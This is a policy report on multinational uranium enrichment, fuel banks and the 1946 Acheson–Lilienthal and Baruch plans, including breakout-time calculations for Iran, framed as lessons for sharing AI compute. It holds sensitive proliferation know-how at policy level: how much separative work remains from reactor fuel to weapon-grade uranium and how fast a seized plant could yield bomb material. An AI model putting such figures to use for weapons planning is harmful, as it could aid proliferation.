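# Multinational uranium enrichment and fuel banks: why states kept national capacity, and what that suggests for shared AI compute

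## How enrichment gives a state a weapons option, and three ways to share it

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium for fuel, but the plants that produce it can also make the explosive material for an atomic bomb. Since 1946 governments have tried to keep civilian enrichment from leading to weapons by proposing international ownership of the plants, joint companies, and fuel reserves reliable enough that a country would see no need for its own plant. Four such ventures went into operation: Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company; Eurodif, a French plant with foreign shareholders; a Russian-led centre at Angarsk in Siberia; and a fuel reserve in Kazakhstan owned by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Some proposals for states to share the computing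 chips behind advanced AI use the same idea.

### From the mine to the reactor, or to the bomb

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split and release heat in a reactor. A few reactor types, such as Canada's Candu, run on natural uranium, but most need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. *Uranium Enrichment*, an introduction from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, describes how producers make that fuel. A conversion plant turns uranium oxide from the mine into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at a fairly low temperature. An enrichment plant divides the gas into two streams, a "product" richer in uranium-235 and "tails" poorer in it. A fabrication plant then makes the product into solid fuel.

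The two isotopes are chemically identical, so enrichment plants exploit their 1.27% difference in mass. Nearly all plants now use gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin in a vacuum at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. Molecules with the heavier uranium-238 move towards the wall, lighter ones gather near the axis, and the operator draws the two off at opposite ends. A single machine changes the mixture only slightly, so operators link many of them in a cascade, each passing richer gas to the next. Centrifuges need about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each unit of enrichment work, compared with about 2,500 for gaseous diffusion, the older method of pumping the gas through porous membranes.

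That unit is the separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort and of a plant's capacity, not the weight of its product. The SWU needed for a batch depend on how much uranium goes in, how far the plant enriches it, and how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the tails. Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5% takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kg of natural uranium with tails at 0.25%. Lowering the tails to 0.20% raises the work to 8.9 SWU but reduces the natural uranium needed to 9.4 kg. A typical large 1,000-megawatt reactor uses about 140,000 SWU a year.

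Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 counts as low-enriched uranium (LEU). At 20% or more it is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons typically use about 90%. The 20% boundary is partly a convention. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, notes in its appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) that, according to published studies, uranium enriched above 10% could make a practical weapon. This now matters in practice because several companies plan to produce LEU enriched to between 5 and 20% for new reactor designs.

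Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also enrich uranium to weapon grade. The operator can feed low-enriched uranium back through the cascades or connect them in a longer series. Most of the work comes early in the process. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a 2005 report by an IAEA international expert group, calculates that uranium enriched to 3.5% has already received six-tenths of the separative work needed for weapon-grade material, and uranium at 20% has received nine-tenths. The later stages take less work because they process less material. A tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kg of power-reactor fuel, or 5.6 kg of weapon-grade uranium, so about seven-eighths of the original tonne has already been removed as tails by the time the plant has made reactor fuel.

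The IAEA's experts thought an existing plant might need only a few months to make enough HEU for one bomb, so the World Nuclear Association is too reassuring when it says that weapon uranium would have to come from specially designed plants. Iran's record supports the experts. According to Kristensen and Korda, Iran held 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% in May 2025, which it had made in plants with a declared civilian purpose. These plants were large enough for a weapons programme but far too small to matter commercially, since their combined capacity of 59,000 to 78,000 SWU a year would have covered about half the needs of one large reactor.

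Analysts call this option nuclear latency, meaning that a state has not made a nuclear weapon but could make one soon after deciding to. Breakout time, a narrower measure, is the time from deciding to break the rules to having enough material for one weapon. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's benchmark for that amount is a "significant quantity", which contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

A state's latent weapons capability comes from its enrichment plant, its enriched material and its know-how. A government can seize a plant on its own territory and use it to make weapons material. It can also divert a stock of enriched uranium, and the closer that stock is to 90% enrichment, the less work remains. Know-how is the hardest to take away, because engineers who have built one plant can build another in secret. The IAEA's experts estimated that enough centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium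 for one device would fit in a good-sized office conference room.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits

Most of the law on this subject comes from the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) publishes. The treaty recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because only they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III they accept IAEA safeguards (accounting, cameras and inspections) on all nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, Article IV protects every member's "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided it keeps the promise in Article II. Members also agree to exchange equipment and information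 as fully as possible.

The word "enrichment" does not appear in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III sets conditions for selling a state equipment for the "production of special fissionable material", a category that includes enriched uranium, so it is hard to read the treaty as banning national enrichment plants. The IAEA's expert group also concluded that a state that honours its promise not to make weapons faces "no legal barrier" to running every stage of the fuel cycle itself. Governments still disagree about the scope of Article IV.

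Safeguards limit what a state can do unobserved with a lawful plant. At a centrifuge plant, inspectors check the declared flows of uranium in and out. They can also enter the cascade hall at short notice to take radiation measurements and environmental samples, since stray particles would reveal enrichment above the declared level. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement, gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared sites. These measures are meant to detect cheating, but inspectors cannot stop a plant from operating. Article X allows a member to leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and it would still have the plant after leaving.

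Anyone who wants fewer national enrichment plants therefore has to persuade states to forgo something the treaty allows them.

### Three ways to share

The most far-reaching proposal is an international body that owns every plant capable of making bomb material. The American Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed this in 1946. A state would give up the right to own or run an enrichment plant and get access to nuclear energy through the body, along with whatever say in decisions the body's rules allow. International ownership is meant to remove both plants and material from national control. It also slows the growth of national know-how, although people who work for the body would still learn how to enrich uranium and could take that knowledge home.

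However, the state that hosts a plant could seize it. The IAEA's experts considered giving such sites a special legal status outside the host's ordinary jurisdiction, which would make a seizure clearly illegal but no harder physically. Germany later suggested a much smaller version of the idea, a single enrichment plant under IAEA control. *Preventing the Spread of Enrichment and Reprocessing*, a paper from about 2007 by the veteran American arms-control official Timbie, lists Germany's proposal among several then in circulation. No government has handed its enrichment plants to an international owner.

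A multinational consortium is an enrichment enterprise that several states or their companies own together. What a partner gives up depends on how the partners treat the technology. Urenco's three founding states pooled their centrifuge work and put plants in all three countries. Each let a joint committee of governments decide on customers, security and technology transfer, and in exchange got a share in a larger and cheaper business than it could have built alone. A Urenco partner keeps a plant on its soil and skilled people to run it, so the consortium removes very little of its latency. But the partner loses privacy, because foreign colleagues work in the plant. A government that wanted to misuse the plant would first have to expel them, which its partners would see.

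In Eurodif, by contrast, only France held the technology. Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran bought shares in one French plant and were entitled to part of its output. The centre at Angarsk in Russia, which has had Kazakh, Armenian and Ukrainian shareholders, follows the same pattern. Specialists call an arrangement a black box when a plant's host or part-owner has no access to the technology inside it. A foreign shareholder in Eurodif or Angarsk gets fuel and perhaps a dividend, but not a plant of its own or the know-how to build one. The host keeps its latency, which mattered little in France and Russia because both already had nuclear weapons.

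The IAEA's experts thought the Eurodif model would do more to prevent proliferation than Urenco's. But they expected it to appeal mainly to states with little interest in managing a plant or gaining advanced technology, which are the states least likely to build a plant anyway.

A fuel bank requires much less of a state. It is a reserve of LEU for states whose normal supply has been cut off, and it supplements the commercial market or a national industry. The insurance it provides is usually modest. Timbie reported that a $150 million reserve then under discussion would provide two or three annual reloads for one typical reactor. What the state gives up depends on the conditions of access. If the bank serves only states without enrichment plants, a state must forgo a plant to qualify, which gives it a stronger incentive to do so. Timbie noted that South Africa, Brazil and Argentina opposed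 that condition as a restriction of their rights. If the bank is open to every state in good standing, a member gives up nothing.

A fuel bank leaves a state's plants, material and know-how in place and addresses only its motive for enriching. It assumes that a state builds an enrichment plant because it fears losing its fuel supply, which may be true of some states. Timbie also listed motives that a fuel guarantee does not address, including the wish to take part in an advanced technology, the need to keep up with regional rivals, and the "deterrent" value of the fuel cycle itself.

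### Who enriches today

Kristensen and Korda count fourteen states with a significant enrichment plant on their territory, but four suppliers hold more than 99% of the capacity. The figures below are sums of Kristensen and Korda's estimates for individual plants in 2025. The information on expansion plans comes mainly from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026).

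| Supplier | Location of plants | Capacity in 2025 (million SWU a year) | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom (Russian state) | Russia | 29.0 | None listed |
| Urenco | Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom, United States | 17.5 | Dutch plant to about 6.6 by 2030; US plant to about 7.1 by 2036 |
| CNNC (Chinese state) | China | 10.7–11.7 | 17 by 2030, in a World Nuclear Association projection |
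| Orano (French) | France | 7.5 | To 10, with first output in 2028; new US plant of 7.4 planned |
| All others | Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Japan, North Korea, Pakistan, United States | About 0.3 | Various |

These figures are estimates and vary by source. The World Nuclear Association puts Russia at 27.1 million SWU, and a Urenco executive told an industry conference that the company's output was 17.2 million, according to Nuclear News' *Panelists talk domestic enrichment expansion at Global 2026* (2026). Urenco's American plant has also grown since the count. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported that the company finished the sixth of eight new cascades there in October 2026, which implies a capacity of about 4.8 million SWU, up from 4.3 million.

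Most of the proliferation concern is about countries in the bottom row. Pakistan enriches uranium for weapons and India for naval reactors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), and North Korea can make HEU. The condition of Iran's plants has been uncertain since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in early 2026. Brazil runs a small civilian plant. Japan's plant has produced nothing since 2019, and there is no evidence of production at Argentina's plant.

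The United States shows that even a country with friendly suppliers can strongly want domestic supply. Its share of world enrichment fell from 64% in 1985 to less than 1% in 2024. The 2024 figure makes sense only if plants are counted by owner, because the large plant in New Mexico belongs to Urenco. The US government is now paying for new domestic capacity, which Urenco, Orano and several American firms are planning or building. The United States already has nuclear weapons, so these plants give it no new weapons option. Its reasons for funding them are commercial and strategic, and a state without nuclear weapons could give the same reasons.

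Most countries with nuclear power have no significant enrichment plant: at least 17 of the 31 where reactors operate, by the World Nuclear Association count that the uranium investment company Yellow Cake cites in *Uranium market*. The ordinary market has sold these countries fuel for decades, and a plant is expensive, so their restraint can't easily be credited to assured supply. *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, attributes much of the restraint after the 1970s to the cost and technical difficulty of enrichment and to a slump in the nuclear market. A state that never wanted a plant is no evidence that fuel banks work, and a shareholder in a consortium may have bought its share for the fuel alone. It is harder to tell whether international ownership, a consortium or a fuel bank ever persuaded a state to forgo a plant that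 it would otherwise have built.

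## The design argument: the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946

No international body has ever owned the world's enrichment plants, so the case for that arrangement rests on reasoning rather than experience. Five American consultants made the case in early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Secretary of State James Byrnes needed a position for talks at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and he asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare one. The committee gave the work to the five consultants, a board led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity and development agency. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and three industrial executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946),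 better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, presented their conclusions after about seven weeks of work. The State Department published it as a basis for discussion, not as policy.

### Why the board gave up on inspection

After Hiroshima many people hoped that governments would outlaw the bomb, keep their own nuclear plants and let international inspectors check them. The consultants began with the same idea but abandoned it because civilian and military nuclear work share most of their steps, from mining to the production of finished uranium or plutonium. (Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor.) If a treaty allowed the plants and banned only the bombs, an inspector in a lawful plant would have to work out what its owner intended to do with the product.

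The board thought that inspecting nationally managed plants properly would be an enormous burden. It cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors for there to be any real hope of preventing diversion. The inspectors would have to check individual people as well as accounts and instruments, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. It didn't explain how the figure of 300 was reached, so the figure is better read as an illustration of the burden than as a measurement.

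Employing many inspectors would not have been enough. They would also have needed to know as much as the operators, because they could not search effectively for a factory that used a method they had never heard of. An operator who discovered a new way to enrich uranium would have strong reason to hide it. But the engineers who could keep up with such discoveries would not want a career in policing, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

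The board was most concerned about national rivalry. A government allowed to run its own plants would want large ones, partly as a military reserve, and would suspect its neighbours of wanting the same. That suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme. More inspectors would not remove the suspicion, and their daily questioning of a country's good faith could make it worse. The board concluded unanimously that a weapons ban relying on inspection alone offered "no prospect of security".

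Later experience does not support a conclusion that strong. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have all run enrichment plants under IAEA inspection without building weapons. But the board was thinking of great powers that might go to war with each other, which is a harder case, and Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium, made in declared plants, is close to what the board feared. The 2021 Nuclear Policy 101 lecture *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* points out that today's non-proliferation system depends on the method the board rejected.

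### What the Authority would own

The board's remedy for rivalry over dangerous plants was to take the plants away from nations. It called an activity dangerous if the activity solved, or could solve with small alterations, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium of the right quality, and turning that material into a weapon. Uranium mining and refining met this test, as did every known method of enrichment, the reactors that produce plutonium, the plants that extract it, and research on atomic explosives.

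An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would carry out all of this work worldwide, and nobody else could lawfully do it. Such a monopoly was conceivable because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but it needs uranium to start the process. A body that controlled the world's uranium would therefore control the whole field.

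States and companies would run the "safe" activities under licence. These included the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and research, small research reactors, and power reactors that burned fuel leased from the Authority. Because the Authority would still own the fuel, it could include a right of entry in the lease. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt from a licensed power reactor would require about one kilowatt from the Authority's own plutonium-producing reactors, which would also generate electricity, so the Authority would produce about half of the world's nuclear power.

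International ownership would make cheating easier to detect. Under the board's plan, any uranium mine, reactor or enrichment plant that the Authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for. An inspector would need to prove only that the facility existed, whereas a ban on weapons alone would require proof that its material was going into bombs.

The Authority's own work would also produce much of the information that inspectors needed. Its geologists would know where the uranium was, and its engineers would learn of new techniques early because they would be developing them. They would visit licensed reactors to give technical help and would see what was going on there. The Authority could choose processes and layouts that were easy to audit, and leave a deposit in the ground if its output would be hard to track. If it suspected a secret site, it might take its evidence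 to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country to admit inspectors.

The plan assumed that a secret weapons programme would be large. The consultants believed that the whole effort, from mine to bomb, was so vast that it "should be impossible to hide", and they wanted the Authority to watch for the heavy electricity use of enrichment plants. That was reasonable for gaseous diffusion, but it is much less so for centrifuges, which are compact and use little power. The consultants thought enrichment plants would probably always be huge and use a lot of power, but added that this was "not a law of nature". According to Nuclear Policy 101, experts in 1946 also believed that uranium was extremely scarce, which made mining look easier to control than it was.

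Smaller plants weaken the case for the Authority because inspectors would be much less likely to find a hidden centrifuge hall. They don't destroy the case, because such a hall would still be proof of a violation as soon as inspectors found it.

### How much warning the plan would give

The board of consultants wanted violations to set off clear danger signals, early enough for other nations to act "alone or in concert". The plan's value therefore depended on how long a violator would need, after the signal, to produce usable weapons. The board estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one of its licensed power reactors would need "some two or three years" to make a small number of bombs. The state would have to shut the reactor down, which others would notice, then clean the fuel of radioactive waste, separate out an ingredient that made it unsuitable for weapons, and build facilities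 to make the bombs.

Denaturing was the most speculative part of the plan. It meant mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element, so that the material would still work in a reactor but not in a bomb. Chemical methods cannot separate the isotopes. The natural choice for uranium-235 is uranium-238, which makes denatured uranium much the same as low-enriched uranium (LEU). For plutonium, the denaturants are plutonium-240 and plutonium-242. They give off heat and stray neutrons, and the neutrons can set off the chain reaction before the bomb has come together properly.

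The board admitted that a state could remove the denaturant with enough effort, and that better bomb designs might one day make removal unnecessary. Newspaper readers missed these caveats. On 9 April 1946 the State Department issued a correction from a group of scientists, which Nuclear Policy 101 quotes. The scientists estimated that a state would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had a plant. They said other nations should not count on denaturing for even a year's delay unless they could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed.

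In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a history of these negotiations written partly for lessons about AI, Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the board's hopes for denaturing were misguided and that the board could plausibly have known this. They note that other scientists and General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, attacked the idea soon after publication. They are right about plutonium. Weapon designers found ways around the early-ignition problem and proved them in tests in the late 1940s, and plutonium from ordinary power reactors can fuel a bomb of several kilotons or more.

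Denaturing worked better for uranium. Nobody can make a bomb from 4% enriched fuel without enriching it further, and governments still rely on this when they treat low-enriched uranium (LEU) as relatively safe to sell. But most of the enrichment work has already been done by that point, so getting from LEU to bomb material takes long only for a state that has no enrichment plant.

The plan also had a gap in how it treated uranium and plutonium together. The board considered a power reactor safe if it contained no extra uranium from which plutonium could form, but uranium denatured with uranium-238 carries that material into the reactor as part of the fuel. According to Nuclear Policy 101, the consultants wrongly assumed that the resulting plutonium would be too impure for weapons.

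This would have upset the bargain with the states, as well as the timetable. Power reactors were the most valuable item on the "safe" list. If denatured plutonium can be used in bombs, reactors that burn it belong on the dangerous list, and the Authority would have had to take over far more than half of the industry. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous to move as knowledge grew, and they wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it. They also asked how the Authority could take an activity back from states after a discovery had shown it to be dangerous, but said only that they believed someone could devise a way.

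### What happens if the host seizes the plant

An international plant has to be in some country, and that country's army will be stronger than the plant's guards. The board acknowledged this. It thought the United Nations might post soldiers at the sites, but expected them to be "little more than a token". Real protection would come from a "strategic balance" in where the Authority put its plants and stockpiles. If every major power had similar facilities on its soil, a government that seized its own would gain no lead, since the others could do the same.

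Under this rule, the Authority would put the balance between nations ahead of economics when deciding where to place its dangerous plants, although a host country could choose the site within its borders and use the electricity. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* would also have the Authority keep its stocks of bomb-usable material as small as it sensibly could, store as much as possible in denatured or dilute form, and design its plants to be hard to convert. It estimates that, with these measures in place, a state would need "a year or more" after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war.

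That estimate is for a wartime arsenal, so it offers less reassurance about a state that wants only one bomb. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, warned that a state might produce one bomb within 12 months of a seizure, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He added that presumably no nation would start a war with a single bomb. But a government might want one for other reasons, such as deterring an attack or frightening a neighbour, and the warning time would then be shorter than the board's estimate.

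In 1946 the large plants were all in the United States. To create the balance, the board would have built enrichment plants and plutonium reactors in several other countries, giving each host something to seize. This makes sense if the aim is to stop one great power from surprising another, but much less if it is to have as few countries as possible close to a bomb, which is what governments have usually wanted from shared enrichment since then. A country without a plant would have had to rely on others to respond to a seizure, and in the board's scheme the response was rearmament or war.

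International ownership would thus have done little to stop a determined host, but it would have given the other powers an unmistakable warning, some months to act, and an equal start if they chose to arm.

### The American monopoly during the transition

The board proposed to move in stages so that the United States would be "in a relatively secure position" if the plan broke down. The Authority would first take control of uranium and thorium supplies around the world. It would take over the production plants later, and weapons research could come last. The United States would also share its secrets in stages, disclosing general theory for the opening talks and the practical knowledge of each field when the Authority was ready to work in it.

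Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it made the proposal, or even when the Authority began operating. The United States would eventually have to stop, but the consultants left the date to negotiation. As Zaidi and Dafoe note, the consultants also did not say whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or handed to the United Nations.

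The consultants argued that the United States would lose its monopoly anyway, within roughly five to twenty years. Acheson's committee thought that disclosing the information needed for the first talks might save a well-equipped rival up to a year in a five-year programme. But the United States would keep its plants, stockpiles and skilled people on its own soil for most of the transition, so it would still be ahead if the effort collapsed.

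Soviet leaders had reason to see the same timetable differently, because in the first stage they would have to admit foreign geologists and give up control of their uranium while the Americans kept their bombs and the factories that made them. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made this criticism in September 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium resources. In his view, Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to proceed.

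The plan to survey Soviet resources early was already in the March report, where Barnard and colleagues insisted that control of raw materials was "an essential prerequisite for all further progress" and had to be the Authority's first job. Wallace, however, was attacking Baruch's version of the plan, and Zaidi and Dafoe likewise treat the early survey as a feature of that version. They call it a "hidden U.S. veto" because America could learn what it wanted and then withdraw, giving up little.

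The consultants designed the finished system in detail but said very little about how to reach it, treating the timetable as a matter for diplomats. They wrote that the timing of America's concessions might decide whether other nations accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked. This was true in a narrow engineering sense, but the plan could give no security against the Soviet Union unless the Soviet Union joined, so it could work only if the Soviets found it acceptable.

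### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Baruch as the American representative partly because Congress and conservative opinion trusted him. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, kept the Authority, the list of dangerous activities and the wide distribution of plants. Baruch had less faith in public ownership than the board did. The Authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, so it would run the plants that made bomb material and own the product, but not necessarily the buildings. Zaidi and Dafoe say that he shifted mining and refining to private industry, but the speech is vaguer. In it, he promised to bring uranium under the Authority's "dominion" and left the form of control to vary from one deposit to another.

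His larger changes concerned punishment. The March report had said little about what would follow a danger signal. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- possessing or separating material suitable for one;
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or held its licence;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
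- running a dangerous project without its permission.

Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such penalties. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use its veto to protect itself from them. If a violator might have a bomb within a year, there would be no time for long debate.

Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch was wrong to make an issue of the veto. If a great power broke the treaty, they reasoned, the United Nations would already have broken down, and the other signatories would be free to respond as they saw fit, including by war, however the Security Council voted. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and call the veto strategically irrelevant. It still mattered politically, because the Soviet Union had few allies in the United Nations and without a veto would have faced judgement by a majority that usually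 sided with Washington.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order of the American plan. *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, an Australian cable about the meeting, summarises his draft treaty. Its members would promise never to use, produce or keep atomic weapons, and to destroy all stocks within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees would deal with the exchange of information and with compliance, and the Security Council would oversee both with its veto intact. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have had to destroy them before there was a system to check on other countries.

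Gromyko initially saw little value in inspection. In July he called its importance "greatly exaggerated" and argued that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, a New Zealand newspaper report. The American board of consultants also thought inspection alone would fail, but it had concluded that nations must give up their plants. Gromyko's alternative depended on nations keeping their promises, an assurance the board had found worthless between rivals.

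The Soviet Union's stated position softened in the autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the change through cables from Stalin's files. In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested proposing permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. Holloway cautions that this does not show that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

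The Commission voted on 30 December, and the *New York Herald Tribune* reported a result of 10–0 for Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Gromyko told the Council in February 1947 that the Americans wanted to secure a monopoly and were delaying a ban on atomic weapons indefinitely by tying it to an elaborate system of control. He complained that eight months had been lost (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947). He wanted governments to sign the ban at once and work out the controls afterwards.

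The Americans had already replied in their proposals for the Commission's report, which Gromyko had cabled to Moscow (Wilson Center, 1946). They accepted that a ban was essential but argued that a ban alone could not protect the countries that obeyed it. Neither side moved far from its position. By January 1952, when both countries had the bomb, the Soviet Union was offering to bring the ban and the controls into force simultaneously, according to a US government chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. It still wanted limits on where the control body could interfere.

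### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One was that the plan had to be carried out in stages. Any sequence would have given one side a temporary advantage, and the two governments did not trust each other enough to accept a temporary disadvantage. Another was a conflict between transparency and security. To be sure there was no secret Soviet bomb programme, the United States would have needed access to so much of the country that Soviet leaders would have seen the inspections as a mortal threat. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both sides.

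Support was also weak in both Washington and Moscow. Many American officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe and expected to stay ahead for years. They knew little about their own arsenal; a military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer thinking and better diplomacy would probably not have saved the talks. Success would have required a very different history, such as one in which Stalin died in 1945 and his successors sought an accommodation, or one in which the two powers were equally strong.

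Other accounts put more of the blame on Washington. Nuclear Policy 101 argues that the United States asked too much by demanding early inspections and an end to the veto, because American planners wrongly assumed that whoever struck first with atomic bombs would win. If a country could protect its forces and hit back, a surprise attack would be far less tempting, and looser controls might have been enough. The historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite for an alternative view, goes further and treats Baruch's plan as a propaganda ploy. OSTI's *International control*, a US Energy Department history, spreads the responsibility more evenly, saying that the United States would not give up its deterrent without adequate controls and the Soviet Union would not give up its veto.

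The timing supports Zaidi and Dafoe. Stalin began his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. A gentler American offer would still have required Stalin to hand over his uranium and let foreigners search for more. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". By that account, Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their weapons, and nobody tested whether a credible offer to disarm would have changed his mind. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

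The Authority offered cheap energy and protection from surprise attack, but the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted nuclear weapons, or at least did not want the other to be the only country with them. Neither was worried about its supply of reactor fuel, since there were no nuclear power stations yet. The talks are therefore weak evidence about whether a state that wanted only electricity would have accepted international ownership.

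The ten votes in favour are not much better evidence. Britain and France were among them, and a country with no plants of its own gave up nothing at the time by voting for the Authority. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960. When President Eisenhower returned to international control in 1953, he proposed a shared pool of fissile material and left the plants in national hands.

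## Calculations of breakout time and cost

The five American consultants of 1946 judged their plan by the warning it would give, and thought a state that seized an international plant would need a year or more to build a useful arsenal. Analysts of centrifuge plants now ask how soon the state would have material for a single weapon. A first answer takes one line of arithmetic:

*breakout time = preparation time + (separative work needed ÷ capacity available)*

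Preparation time is the time the state needs before it can start making weapon-grade uranium, spent on steps such as removing inspectors and adapting the plant, or first building a plant if it has none. The separative work is the amount needed to produce one significant quantity, and the capacity is the number of SWU the plant can perform in a year.

### Why a fuel plant is large by weapons standards

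An enrichment plant has the same capacity whether it makes reactor fuel or weapons material. *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compares this capacity to a pump of fixed power, which can raise a lot of water a short way or a little water much higher. Reactor fuel is like the first case, because it is a large amount of uranium enriched a little. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, puts the work needed at 120,000 separative work units (SWU) for one reactor's yearly fuel and about 5,000 for one weapon.

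Starting from enriched uranium shortens breakout time because much of the separative work is already done. Princeton researchers Glaser, Mian and von Hippel (2015) calculated that producing one significant quantity takes about 4,700 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium, 1,800 from uranium enriched to 3.5%, and 500 from uranium enriched to 20%.

In the best-known example, Iran in 2015 had about 9,000 working centrifuges of its oldest type, each producing roughly 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. The Washington Institute calculated that they would have needed six to seven months to make enough material for one weapon from natural uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives 1.6 months for the same number of machines, which is possible only if Iran started from its stock of enriched uranium. Those machines would have taken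 10.7 years to make one year's fuel for Bushehr, Iran's only power reactor.

The nuclear agreement that Iran and six powers reached that July reduced Iran's enrichment capacity and increased the enrichment work it would need to do to make a weapon. It limited Iran to 5,060 of these centrifuges for ten years, and for fifteen years it capped the stock of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride at 300 kg, too little for one weapon. According to *Building on the Iran Deal* (Glaser, Mian and colleagues, 2015), these limits lengthened breakout time from about two months to about a year. The stock limit had the larger effect. On the Princeton figures, and at 1 SWU per machine, the cut in centrifuges alone would have raised the enrichment time from 2.4 months to 4.3, removing the stock alone would have raised it to 6.3, and both together would have raised it to 11.

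These results are less exact than they look. US officials estimated that each Iranian centrifuge produced 0.9 to 1 SWU a year, while Tehran used 0.66, which lengthens the breakout time from 11 months to 17. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* cautions that the calculations also assume every machine works perfectly and leave out the time a country might need to design and assemble the weapon. Breakout time is most useful for comparing arrangements, since the same errors affect them all.

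### One reactor, four arrangements

Suppose a country wants secure fuel for its one large reactor. It could build its own enrichment plant with a capacity of 100,000 SWU a year, host the same plant with foreign partners running it, buy a share in a plant abroad, or rely on a claim on a fuel bank. Suppose relations then break down, and the country expels its partners or withdraws from the arrangement.

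| Arrangement | What the country still holds | Time to material for one weapon | Know-how that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| National plant | The plant, its stock and its staff | Preparation, plus about 17 days from natural uranium or 7 from 3.5% LEU | All of it |
| Same plant at home, run by foreign partners | The plant and any stock on site | The same 17 or 7 days, with longer preparation if local staff have never run it | All of it if the technology is the host's own; at most how to operate the plant if it is a black box |
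| Share in a plant abroad | A legal claim and any fuel already delivered | Years, unless it has a secret plant | None from a black box; possibly enough to start a programme if the partners shared technology |
| No plant, claim on a fuel bank | Any fuel already delivered | Years, unless it has a secret plant | Only what it had before |

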